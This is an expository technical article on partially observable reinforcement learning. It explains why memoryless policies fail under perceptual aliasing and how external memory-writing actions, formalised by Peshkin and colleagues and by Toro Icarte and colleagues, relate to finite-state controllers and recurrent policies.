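# Memory-writing actions in partially observable reinforcement learning, and what they imply for myopic agents

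## Why acting on the present observation alone can fail

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many tasks the agent observes only part of the situation, and a fact that matters now may have been visible only earlier, so the agent needs memory. Designers usually build memory into the agent as an internal state that changes from step to step. They can also put it in an external store that the agent observes at every step and changes through its actions. An action that changes the store is called a memory-writing action.

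### States, observations and returns

The standard model of a task with nothing hidden from the agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, which describes it fully enough that knowing earlier states would not improve predictions of what comes next. The agent takes an action aₜ and receives a numerical reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state. The probability of moving to state s′ with reward r, after action a in state s, is p(s′, r | s, a). Many tasks run in episodes, which are separate attempts that each begin in a state drawn from a distribution μ.

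A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each situation, while a random (or stochastic) policy gives each action a probability. Policies compete on their expected return, the discounted sum of rewards

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give another reading of the same sum: it equals the expected total reward of a run that has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

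An agent that observes the state of an MDP does not need memory to act optimally. Some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state, because the state already contains all the information from the past that is relevant to future transitions and rewards.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation oₜ and never sees the state sₜ. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a POMDP by adding to the MDP a set of observations and a probability ω(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. A memoryless, or reactive, policy chooses the action aₜ from oₜ alone. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot following such a policy in an office building would do the same thing at every corridor junction that looks the same.

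### Two rooms that look alike

Observations are called aliased when several states produce the same one, a problem also known as perceptual aliasing. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives the smallest example of the harm this does, with two states, two actions and a single observation. The states can be thought of as two rooms that look identical. Action A always leads to room 1 and action B always leads to room 2, whichever room the agent is in. The agent receives a reward of +R when it changes rooms and −R when it stays where it was. It should therefore choose B in room 1 and A in room 2, but its observation is the same in both rooms.

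The agent receives the same observation in both rooms, so a deterministic memoryless policy must repeat one action forever. Suppose that action is A. If the agent starts in room 2, which is the better start for this policy, it earns R once, then stays in room 1 and loses R at every step. Its return is R − γR/(1 − γ).

A memoryless policy can do better by choosing at random, taking A with probability q. After any step, the agent is in room 1 with probability q, where its expected reward is R(1 − 2q), and otherwise in room 2, where its expected reward is R(2q − 1). Its average reward per step is therefore −R(1 − 2q)². This reaches its maximum of 0 at q = ½, so no memoryless policy can do better here over the long run than tossing a fair coin.

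Memory makes the problem trivial because the agent can alternate between A and B. It can go wrong only on the first step, and after that it changes rooms every time. The table gives the returns for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (deterministic, memoryless) | −10 | −8 | −9 |
| Fair coin (random, memoryless) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B … (with memory) | 8 | 10 | 9 |
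| Best policy that sees the room | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To gain those 9 points, the agent needs only one bit of memory, which records its last action. A record of past observations, however long, would not help, because every observation is identical. What an agent needs to remember depends on the task, and may be its own past actions rather than its observations.

The last column averages over the two starting rooms, and some average like this is unavoidable. In an MDP, one policy is best from every state, but Singh and colleagues construct POMDPs in which no memoryless policy is best from every state, because a change that helps in one hidden state hurts in another with the same observation. Below, "the best memoryless policy" means the one that is best on average over the starting distribution.

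Random choice has some practical use beyond this toy example. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, trained random memoryless policies on four problems, including the two-room problem. In one, the agent had to assign incoming jobs to three servers while seeing only the type of the waiting job, but not how full the servers were. The learned policy placed 95% of jobs, against 87% for the best deterministic memoryless policy. In a small grid world with 11 states and six observations, the learned policy earned a reward of 0.047 per step, against 0.024 for the best deterministic one. But a method with memory had reached 0.12 on the same grid, after longer training. Random choice keeps an agent from repeating the same mistake forever, but it gives the agent no information about where it is.

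### Histories and belief states

An agent can in principle use its whole history, the sequence o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ of observations and actions, and a history-based policy may depend on all of it. But the history grows at every step, and most of its detail is useless. The belief state b compresses the history into the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. Kaelbling and colleagues describe b as a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has the correct b, no further fact about its past would improve its knowledge of the current state or raise its expected reward.

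The update from b to a new belief b′, after action a and observation o, is an application of Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = ω(o | s′, a) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the observation. The factor ω then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state (in this version, the observation may also depend on the action). Dividing by Pr(o | a, b) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

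Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. The actions EAST and WEST move the agent in the named direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves EAST and does not see the goal.

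- The agent is now in cell 1 if it started there or in cell 2 and the move failed: ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.067.
- It is in cell 2 if it started in cell 1 and the move worked: ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.300.
- It is in cell 4 if it started there and pushed against the wall: ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.300.
- The remaining 0.333 belongs to the goal cell, and the observation rules that out.

Dividing the three remaining probabilities by their total of 0.667 gives a belief of 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If the agent moves EAST again and still doesn't see the goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to turn round, because it is probably in cell 4. An agent with a memoryless policy of always going EAST doesn't track this belief, so in cell 4 it keeps pushing against the wall until a failed move carries it west, which takes ten steps on average.

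Memory matters even more when the agent has to collect evidence before it acts. In another problem from the same paper, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Starting from even odds, one sound from the left raises the belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening that door to about +6.7.

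An agent that responds only to the latest sound cannot tell a second matching sound from a first. Its best policy is to listen forever, losing 1 at every step. The optimal policy listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door, gaining roughly 1.1 per step before discounting. This requires the agent to remember only a small count, whose size depends on how accurate listening is. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered that accuracy to 0.65, the optimal policy required a lead of five.

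Current work still takes belief states as its reference point. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same recursive update for agents built on language models, where an observation may be a snippet of a retrieved document and the hidden state is the true state of the task. However, the update requires known transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent normally lacks at the start. The agent also still needs memory, because it must carry b from each step to the next.

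### Two results from 1994

The two-room example also proves the general claim by Toro Icarte and colleagues that the best memoryless policy can be "arbitrarily worse" than the best history-based one. Averaged over the starting rooms, the alternating policy beats the fair coin by γR/(1 − γ), and this gap has no upper bound because R can be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues use the same example to show that random memoryless policies can be arbitrarily better than deterministic ones, but still arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state.

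The gap can be arbitrarily large partly because rewards can be rescaled. Multiplying every reward by a thousand multiplies every gap by a thousand as well. If all rewards lie between −R and R, no two policies on any problem can differ by more than 2R/(1 − γ). But even with R fixed at 1, the coin-flip policy earns 0 where 9 points are available, and the difference grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Ignoring hidden state can therefore greatly reduce return even when little is hidden, since the agent in this example confuses only two states.

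The result also covers only the worst case, not typical ones. Hasinoff (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State*, notes an important class of POMDPs in which the best memoryless policy is close to optimal despite poor observations. He expects memoryless policies to do badly mainly when the agent must go out of its way to gather information, as in the tiger problem. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites an integer-programming method for finding memoryless policies that came within 20% of the optimal value on 60% of a large set of benchmark problems.

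The other result, by Michael Littman, is that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. An efficient method that solved every instance would also yield efficient methods for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, including many for which nobody has found one. The difficulty lies in the number of candidates. With 20 observations and four actions, there are 4²⁰ deterministic memoryless policies, about a trillion. Each is easy to evaluate by solving a system of linear equations. But the action taken at one observation changes which hidden states lie behind the others, so the best actions can't be chosen one observation at a time.

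Allowing random policies does not remove the difficulty. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, proved that finding the best random policy is NP-hard even for an agent that observes nothing and repeats one set of action probabilities forever. Approximating the best policy is also hard in general. According to Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, an efficient method can always come within a chosen tolerance of the best memoryless policy only if P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has an efficient solution.

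The case for memory is that it makes better policies available, not that it makes the search for them easier. In the classification by Vlassis and colleagues, finding the best history-based policy can be PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete, and the exact problem has no general algorithm. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) showed that the search remains NP-hard even with a small, fixed amount of memory.

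NP-hardness is again a worst-case result, and particular problems can be quite tractable. Hasinoff reports that Loch and Singh found optimal memoryless policies for several small problems from the literature with Sarsa(λ), a learning method that spreads the credit for a reward over the steps leading up to it. Simpler methods that look one step ahead are less reliable. Singh and colleagues describe a case in which two observations are both followed by the same aliased observation, with no immediate reward. One of them reliably leads to a reward of 2 a step later and the other does not, yet the one-step learning rule TD(0) assigns them the same value, because the aliased observation does not show which of them came before it.

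### The recurrent policy

The usual remedy is a recurrent policy, which keeps an internal state zₜ. At each step it computes zₜ from the previous state zₜ₋₁, the last action and the new observation, then uses zₜ to choose an action. In practice z is normally a vector of numbers inside a neural network, often a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which has adjustable gates that control what it keeps and discards. Nobody has to specify what z should contain. Training could shape it into something like a belief state, or into a single bit that records the last action, as the two rooms require. Training takes more computation, however, because gradients, which are used to adjust the network, have to be passed back through the whole sequence of observations and actions. Toro Icarte and colleagues give this as a reason to consider the other remedy, a policy that stays memoryless and writes to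 an external memory.

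## How writing to memory becomes an action on the environment

A memoryless policy can still use information about the past if its current observation contains that information. Someone who puts a book by the front door in the evening doesn't have to remember it in the morning, because they will see it. Similarly, an agent with external memory observes the memory's contents at every step, so its policy doesn't have to retain anything between steps.

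### Origins of the idea

Michael Littman, who proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, also proposed an early way around the limits of such policies. Toro Icarte and colleagues trace the idea to 1993, when he discussed a hypothetical agent that could learn to control an external memory made of bits. In 1994 he searched for policies that control such a memory. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), explain that he assumed complete knowledge of the problem's probabilities and used branch and bound, a search that discards a group of policies once it has shown that none can beat the best found so far. They also mention earlier versions of the architecture in classifier systems, which learn sets of if-then rules.

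In his 1998 doctoral thesis, Mario Martín dropped the assumption of known probabilities. His algorithms learned by trial and error and found good policies for complex tasks, including simulated visual search and stacking blocks. However, every task had to consist of reaching a goal, and some deterministic policy had to be able to reach it from every starting state within a set number of steps. The algorithms also did not search for short routes.

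Peshkin and colleagues wanted to keep Martín's success without these restrictions, so they applied more general learning methods to the same architecture. They called the approach stigmergic, after stigmergy, a term from the study of insects for how the results of an insect's activity prompt further activity. Roboticists had borrowed the term for robots whose changes to the world affect what they do later, usually in a useful way. The 1999 paper's everyday examples include the book by the door, writing a grocery list and tying a string around a finger. In each case, a person changes what they will perceive later so that a simple reaction to it will be the right one.

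A store can work as memory without special write actions. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study agents helped by paths on the ground, including trails that form as a side effect of moving. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that the agent made some other particular observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she finds a folded page, she can be certain that she saw it unfolded before. They prove that at least one observation can always be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing information about the next observation. A memory-writing action is more deliberate, because it gives the agent direct control over part of what it will observe next and, in the usual construction, has no other effect.

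After 1999 the idea attracted little work. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention one exception, from 2016, in which Marvin Zhang and colleagues replaced the bits with real numbers. Toro Icarte's group then defined the architecture more generally, to cover bits and other kinds of memory.

### The load-unload problem

Peshkin and colleagues tested their agents on a small problem that later papers reused. A cart runs along a track with five locations. It starts empty at the unloading location on the left, picks up a load at the loading location on the right, and receives a reward when it brings the load back, which ends the episode. Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, sets the reward at 1 and counts eight states, four for the outward trip and four for the return. The cart can move left or right, and it can observe only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in the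 middle.

The cart can't observe whether it is loaded. In the three middle locations it should go right when empty and left when loaded, but its observation is the same in all six cases. A deterministic memoryless policy that goes right in the middle never brings the load back, and one that goes left never collects it. A cart that picks left or right with equal probability at every step in the middle finishes, but takes 32 steps on average, when eight are enough.

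One bit of external memory solves the problem. The bit starts at 0, and the cart changes it to 1 at the loading location. In the middle, the cart goes right if it observes a 0 and left if it observes a 1. This policy is still memoryless because it depends only on the cart's current observation, which now includes the bit. The bit records whether the cart is loaded, which its ordinary observation does not reveal.

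### The formal construction

Toro Icarte and colleagues start from an ordinary POMDP and add an external memory, which they define as a tuple ⟨M, W, Γ, η⟩:

- M is a finite set of memory states, the possible contents of the store.
- W is a finite set of memory-writing actions.
- Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′) is the probability that the contents change from m to m′. It can depend on the write w, the observation o on which the agent acted, its ordinary action a, the reward r and the next observation o′.
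- η is the probability distribution of the contents at the start of an episode.

In the load-unload problem, M = {0, 1} and W = {write 0, write 1}. Γ gives probability 1 to whichever value the cart writes, and η gives probability 1 to 0. In other problems, because Γ is a probability distribution, it could describe a store in which one write in a hundred fails. It could also describe a store that records every reward, whatever the agent writes.

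An episode begins with a state s₀ drawn from μ, an observation o₀ drawn from ω and memory contents m₀ drawn from η. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the pair ⟨oₜ, mₜ⟩.
2. It chooses a pair of actions ⟨aₜ, wₜ⟩, one for the world and one for the memory.
3. The world produces the reward rₜ and moves to the state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities given by p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ).
4. The new state produces an observation oₜ₊₁, with probabilities given by ω.
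5. The memory changes to mₜ₊₁, with probabilities given by Γ.
6. The agent receives rₜ and observes ⟨oₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁⟩, and the next step begins.

The write does not affect the world's response in steps 3 and 4, because p does not depend on w. It can affect future rewards only through the agent, which may choose a different action when it observes different memory contents. The agent chooses the write before it sees the next observation, oₜ₊₁, but this is no disadvantage, because it can decide whether to record anything about oₜ₊₁ at the next step.

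The original environment and its memory together form a memory-augmented environment, which is itself a POMDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues define this enlarged POMDP by building each of its parts from the originals:

- A state is a triple ⟨s, m, o⟩, made up of the world's state, the memory contents and the latest observation.
- An observation is the pair ⟨m, o⟩.
- An action is the pair ⟨a, w⟩.
- The starting probability of ⟨s, m, o⟩ is μ(s) · η(m) · ω(o | s).

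Its transition rule is the product of three probabilities:

p′(⟨s′, m′, o′⟩, r | ⟨s, m, o⟩, ⟨a, w⟩) = p(s′, r | s, a) · ω(o′ | s′) · Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′)

The factors correspond to steps 3, 4 and 5, in which the world changes state, the new state produces an observation, and then the memory changes. The agent sees the m and o parts of the combined state exactly, but not s. The rewards and discount factor are unchanged, so writing to memory does not itself add or subtract reward.

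The state includes the current observation as well as s and m because the agent may decide to save that observation. The transition rule must then depend on which observation the agent saw, and s does not always determine this, because observations can be random. In the tiger problem, a sound indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. If the state held only s and m, the environment would have to draw a new sound to put in the memory. Two independent sounds disagree with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so about a quarter of the time the memory would record something the agent had not heard.

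A similar mismatch could arise with the next observation. Γ may use o′, so the environment has to draw o′ while updating the memory. If it then drew another observation to show the agent, the two could differ. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing each observation once and keeping it in the state, so that the memory update and the agent use the same one.

The load-unload problem shows how much larger the new POMDP is. Combining the problem's eight states and three observations with two memory states gives 48 triples, but only 16 can occur because each location always produces the same observation. In the new POMDP, the agent has six observations instead of three and four actions instead of two.

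Since the enlarged problem is a POMDP, any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for a memoryless policy in it. Toro Icarte and colleagues added each of their memories to a common reinforcement-learning toolkit in fewer than 40 lines of code. The best memoryless policy for the enlarged problem is at least as good as the best one for the original, since the agent can always ignore the memory. But s is still hidden, so the enlarged problem is generally not an MDP, and the hardness results for memoryless policies still apply.

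Peshkin and colleagues describe an agent with two components, a set of memory bits and a reinforcement-learning agent that reads and writes them. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead place the memory in the environment. The policy receives the same inputs and chooses from the same actions in both descriptions, so a given policy produces the same behaviour under either one.

### Separate writes and joined writes

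Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to give an agent control over L bits of memory. With separate writes, the agent chooses at each step either to take an ordinary action or to change one bit. With joined writes, it takes an ordinary action and sets all L bits in the same step. The formal construction pairs every ordinary action with a write, so it describes joined writes directly. It can also describe separate writes if the world has an action that does nothing, which the agent takes whenever it changes a bit.

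Joined writes can require many more actions than separate writes. Separate writes need two actions for each of the L memory bits, one to set it to 1 and one to clear it to 0, so an agent with |A| ordinary actions has |A| + 2L actions in all. (Peshkin and colleagues mention only L new actions in their general description, which would be enough if each one flipped a bit, but their experiments used a set action and a clear action.) Joined writes multiply the number of ordinary actions by 2ᴸ, the number of possible settings of the bits. With four ordinary actions and six bits, separate writes give 4 + 12 = 16 actions and joined writes give 4 × 64 = 256.

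The difference matters most for methods that keep a table with a separate value for each action at each observation. Six bits have 64 possible settings, so each ordinary observation becomes 64 observations. The table then has 64 × 16 = 1,024 entries per ordinary observation with separate writes, and 64 × 256 = 16,384 with joined writes. Peshkin and colleagues say they usually chose separate writes because of such considerations.

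Making memory writes separate actions keeps the action set smaller, but each write takes a time step. The next table shows the cart going through a full episode of the load-unload problem under each arrangement, using the one-bit policy above.

| Location | Loaded (hidden) | Observation | Bit | Joined writes: action and write | Separate writes: action or write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | left end | 0 | right, write 0 | right |
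| 2 | no | middle | 0 | right, write 0 | right |
| 3 | no | middle | 0 | right, write 0 | right |
| 4 | no | middle | 0 | right, write 0 | right |
| 5 | yes | right end | 0 | left, write 1 | set the bit to 1 |
| 5 | yes | right end | 1 | (does not occur) | left |
| 4 | yes | middle | 1 | left, write 1 | left |
| 3 | yes | middle | 1 | left, write 1 | left |
| 2 | yes | middle | 1 | left, write 1 (reward) | left (reward) |

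The two versions differ only at the loading location. With joined writes, the cart sets the bit and moves off in the same step, and finishes in eight steps. With separate writes, it spends an extra step there setting the bit, and finishes in nine. Peshkin and colleagues used separate writes in their experiments and reported an optimal length of nine steps, which fits eight moves and one write.

With separate writes, the number of steps also depends on what the policy uses the bit to mean. Peshkin and colleagues describe the solution with the opposite code, in which the cart sets the bit to 1 at the unloading location and clears it at the loading location. If the bit starts at 0, that policy needs two writes and takes ten steps. With joined writes, the cart finishes in eight steps under either code.

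An extra step lowers the return because of discounting. With joined writes, the reward arrives at the eighth step and is worth γ⁷, or 0.478 when γ = 0.9. With separate writes, it arrives at the ninth step and is worth γ⁸, or 0.430. The cart makes the same moves and delivers the same load in both cases, but using a separate step to write one bit reduces its return by 10%.

In the load-unload problem, this loss does not change which policy is best, because a deterministic policy without memory earns nothing. It can change the best policy when memory brings a smaller benefit. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 without using its memory, or a reward of 1.05 one step later by writing one bit. At γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth only 0.945, so the best policy under this objective does not write to memory. At this discount factor, one extra write is worthwhile only if it increases later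 rewards by more than 11%, and six extra writes only if they increase them by more than 88%. Peshkin and colleagues call this effect a bias, since it comes from how the designer arranged the writes and not from the task.

Their correction is to discount later rewards after ordinary actions but not after memory writes. In a method such as Sarsa, which updates the value of each action from the reward and the value of the next action, this means replacing γ with 1 whenever the agent has just written to memory. The reward in the load-unload problem is then worth γ⁷ again, as it is with joined writes.

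The correction also removes any reason to write sparingly. A cart that sets and clears its bit fifty times before leaving has the same corrected return as one that leaves at once. A limit on episode length can restore a reason to finish. Peshkin and colleagues stopped each trial after four times the optimal number of steps and gave a final reward of −1 if the agent had not reached the goal.

Even if the discount is changed, a separate write still uses a time step, which matters when an agent has only a fixed number of steps. In the version of the problem in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, each trial starts at the loading location and lasts 100 steps. On a track with five locations, a cart that shuttles back and forth for the whole trial can make 13 deliveries with joined writes, but at most 10 with separate writes, because it has to stop at each end to change its bit. Separate writes do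 more harm in a world that keeps moving while the agent writes, since a car on the road can't safely stand still the way the cart can.

Demir gives the need to stop as his reason for preferring joined writes. To compare his own method fairly with that of Peshkin and colleagues, he reimplemented theirs so that the agent sets its whole memory together with each ordinary action. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use joined writes throughout. Both papers restrict what the agent can write to keep the number of actions manageable.

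### Four kinds of memory

Toro Icarte and colleagues compare four kinds of external memory, each with a size k. The table shows how many actions an agent with four ordinary actions has when memory writes are joined to them and k is 6.

| Memory | What it contains | What the agent can write | Actions when k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bk | k bits | any setting of the bits | 256 |
| Kk | the last k observations before the current one | nothing, because saving is automatic | 4 |
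| Ok | the last k observations that the agent chose to save | save or skip | 8 |
| OAk | the last k pairs of observation and action that the agent chose to save | save or skip | 8 |

A Bk memory consists of free bits. The new contents are whatever the agent writes, so m′ = w. Littman proposed this kind of memory, and Peshkin and colleagues tested it. The bits have no fixed meaning, so what they represent depends on how the policy uses them.

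Kk is a buffer with k slots. At every step, the current observation o enters and the oldest one drops out, which changes the contents from ⟨o¹, o², …, oᵏ⟩ to ⟨o², …, oᵏ, o⟩. The set W has only one element, so the agent doesn't choose what to store. Since it also sees its current observation, an agent with a K1 memory acts on the last two observations.

Ok works like Kk, except that the agent decides at each step whether to save. If it saves, the current observation enters the buffer and the oldest one drops out. If it skips, the buffer stays as it is. Demir independently describes almost the same memory and calls the two choices push and skip.

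OAk adds the ordinary action to each saved observation, so each new entry is the pair ⟨o, a⟩. All three buffers start empty, and none uses the reward or the next observation, although the general definition of Γ allows both.

In the load-unload problem, an Ok memory needs only one slot. The cart saves its observation at each end of the track and saves nothing elsewhere. In the middle, it moves away from whichever end is in the buffer. Demir's trained agent behaved this way, changing its memory only at the ends.

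A Kk memory needs three slots for the same task. The cart passes through two other middle locations before reaching location 4 on the outward trip and location 2 on the return trip. The last two observations are therefore identical in both cases, although the cart should go right in the first and left in the second. Only the third slot shows which end it came from. Each additional middle location requires another slot, whereas an Ok memory still needs only one.

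Ok and Kk don't help in the two-room problem, where the agent has to know its last action, because their buffers can only hold copies of a single observation. An OA1 memory is enough if the agent saves at every step. One free bit is also enough, since the agent can write 0 when it takes action A and 1 when it takes action B.

Free bits are the most flexible memory per slot, but they let the agent record things that never happened. If the cart writes a 1 halfway along the outward trip, its policy will turn it round before it has collected anything. An Ok memory prevents this mistake, because the right end of the track can't appear in the buffer unless the cart has been there. The buffer therefore gives the same kind of guarantee about the past as the folded page in Martin and colleagues' example. With a free bit, that guarantee depends on how the policy has used it.

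An agent that can save only true observations may still save unhelpful ones. With an O1 memory, a cart that saves its observation in the middle of the track overwrites its record of the end it came from, and it doesn't know which way to go until it reaches an end again. The agent has fewer actions to choose from at each step, but it may have to learn what to do in many more situations. With three possible observations, an O6 buffer can have 1,093 different contents, compared with 64 for six free bits.

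## When a memoryless policy with external memory equals a policy with internal state

A recurrent policy stores its memory inside the agent, while a memoryless policy with external memory stores it in the environment. With the same number of memory states, and under a few conditions on timing and randomness, the two can produce the same behaviours.

### Translating in both directions

A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite set Z of internal states, a rule for acting in each and a rule for moving between them. In a typical definition, from *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024), the controller samples its action from a distribution that depends on its internal state and the observation. These also determine its next internal state. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) lets the next state be random too, and combines both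 rules into κ(a, z′ | o, z), the joint probability that the controller takes action a and moves to state z′, given observation o and internal state z.

This has the same form as a memoryless policy π(a, w | o, m) that chooses an action and a write together. Suppose that the external memory consists of free bits, so its new contents are whatever the agent writes. The memory contents can then serve as the internal states, and each write as a move to the next state:

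κ(a, z′ | o, z) = π(a, w | o, m), where z = m and z′ = w

This equation turns a memoryless policy π into a controller whose internal states are the memory contents. Conversely, given a controller κ, a designer can build an external memory with M = W = Z, draw its first contents from the controller's starting distribution, and use κ as the policy.

To check that the behaviour is the same, take any complete run of states, observations, memory contents, actions and rewards. With external memory, its probability is

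μ(s₀) · ω(o₀ | s₀) · η(m₀) · ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ, mₜ₊₁ | oₜ, mₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) · ω(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) ]

where ∏ₜ multiplies the bracket over all time steps. For the controller, κ(aₜ, zₜ₊₁ | oₜ, zₜ) replaces the π factor, and the two are equal by construction. The starting distributions of z and m are also equal, and the remaining factors come from the original POMDP. Every run therefore has the same probability under both descriptions, and so does any event defined by the runs, such as reaching a goal within ten steps.

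*Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) similarly makes k copies of every state, one for each memory state, and lets the policy choose the next copy along with its action. Some controller with k internal states can meet a given specification in the original POMDP if and only if some memoryless policy can meet it in the enlarged one. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* bases its NP-hardness result on this correspondence, since finding the best deterministic controller is the same as finding the best deterministic memoryless policy in a combined POMDP.

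### Conditions on order and randomness

The translation requires the policy to choose the action and the write jointly. The controllers in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2002) draw a new internal state after each observation, then draw an action that depends on that state. A memoryless policy can do the same by drawing the write w first, then drawing the action with probabilities that depend on w. If it draws the two independently, the memory may not match the action.

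The two-room problem shows how sampling the action and the memory write independently can reduce reward. Suppose the agent picks its first action by tossing a coin, records that action in one bit, and afterwards takes the opposite of the action it last recorded. With joint sampling, it changes rooms on every step after the first. With independent sampling, the bit is wrong half the time after the first step, so the expected reward on the second step is 0 instead of R. Deterministic policies avoid this problem because ⟨o, m⟩ determines both the action and the memory write. An OAk memory also avoids it, because it automatically records the action the agent took.

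Another difference is when the internal state changes. In the policy graphs of *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, each internal state, or node, has its own action probabilities, so the action depends only on the node. The next observation then determines the move to another node. *My Brain is Full* (2013) contrasts this tight link between memory and action with "free finite memory" policies, which can separate the two.

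External memory can reproduce such a graph by storing the previous node. At each step, the policy takes the stored node and the new observation as input, samples the next node, acts according to it and stores it. It may need one extra memory state for the start of an episode, when there is no previous node. Conversely, a graph can reproduce a policy with free bits using at most |A| · |M| nodes, one for each pair ⟨a, w⟩. This gives four nodes for the load-unload cart, although its one-bit policy uses only two of them, "right, write 0" and "left, write 1". A count of internal states is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

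The controller's update must also have access to everything that can affect the external memory, including the reward or the next observation if the memory-writing distribution Γ uses them. An external memory can reproduce every controller with |M| internal states only if the agent can write any contents at any time. Free bits allow this, but an Ok buffer does not, so a policy with an Ok buffer corresponds to a controller restricted to certain moves between states. Separate writes also prevent an exact match, because the environment advances one step while the agent writes.

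### Recurrent networks as writers

A recurrent policy fits the same scheme if each new hidden state counts as a write. Suppose an external store contains the previous hidden state and action, ⟨zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁⟩. A memoryless policy that observes this pair and oₜ can compute zₜ with the same weights and calculations as the network, draw aₜ, and write ⟨zₜ, aₜ⟩ for the next step. The only difference is that the values carried between steps are stored externally.

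These numbers are continuous, so the store has infinitely many possible contents, but the definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues requires M and W to be finite. The comparison of runs still works if a rule for computing the next vector replaces the table of write probabilities. A real computer stores each number with limited precision, so strictly speaking the network is a finite-state controller. But a hidden state of 128 numbers with 32 bits each has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, too many for any algorithm to keep a separate entry for each, so the policy has to generalise between similar vectors.

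The hidden state is also usually a deterministic function of the network's inputs, so the same observation and store contents always produce the same zₜ. The network therefore never tries a different write to see whether it leads to more reward, and training cannot make one write more likely than another, as it can with ordinary actions. Training can instead use gradients to calculate how a small change in zₜ would affect later outputs. A recurrent network and a policy that samples its writes may therefore behave identically once trained, yet call for different training methods.

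### How much memory is enough

The equivalence holds between external and internal memory of the same size, but it does not determine how much memory a task needs. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a condition under which a memoryless policy with external memory can do as well as any history-based policy.

A rule f(m, o, a) chooses what to write for each combination of memory contents, observation and action. A memory is sufficiently expressive if some such rule never leaves it with the same contents after two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different belief states. Histories that end in different observations can share contents, because the agent sees the observation anyway. The pair ⟨o, m⟩ then identifies the belief state. An optimal policy needs only the belief state, so the best memoryless policy in the memory-augmented environment gets as much reward as the best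 history-based policy in the original one.

For k free bits, they prove that the following is enough:

k ≥ ⌈log₂|O|⌉ + ⌈log₂|A|⌉ + ⌈log₂u⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. The number u is the largest number of different belief states that the agent could have after histories ending in the same observation.

The proof divides the memory into three fields, which record the previous observation, the previous action and the previous belief state. The belief field stores the previous belief as its position in a list of the beliefs that were possible at the previous observation, so it needs at most u values. The belief update requires only these three items and the current observation. At each step the agent works out its current belief, chooses an action and overwrites the fields.

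Suppose that |O| = 4, |A| = 2 and u = 3:

- Four observations need log₂4 = 2 bits.
- Two actions need log₂2 = 1 bit.
- Three beliefs need log₂3 ≈ 1.58, which rounds up to 2 bits.

The total is 5 bits, which have 32 possible settings. The scheme uses at most 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 of them. One of the other eight can mark the start of an episode, when there is no previous step to record. The published proof assigns no setting to this case. If |O|, |A| and u are all powers of 2, the scheme may have no spare setting and need an extra one for this.

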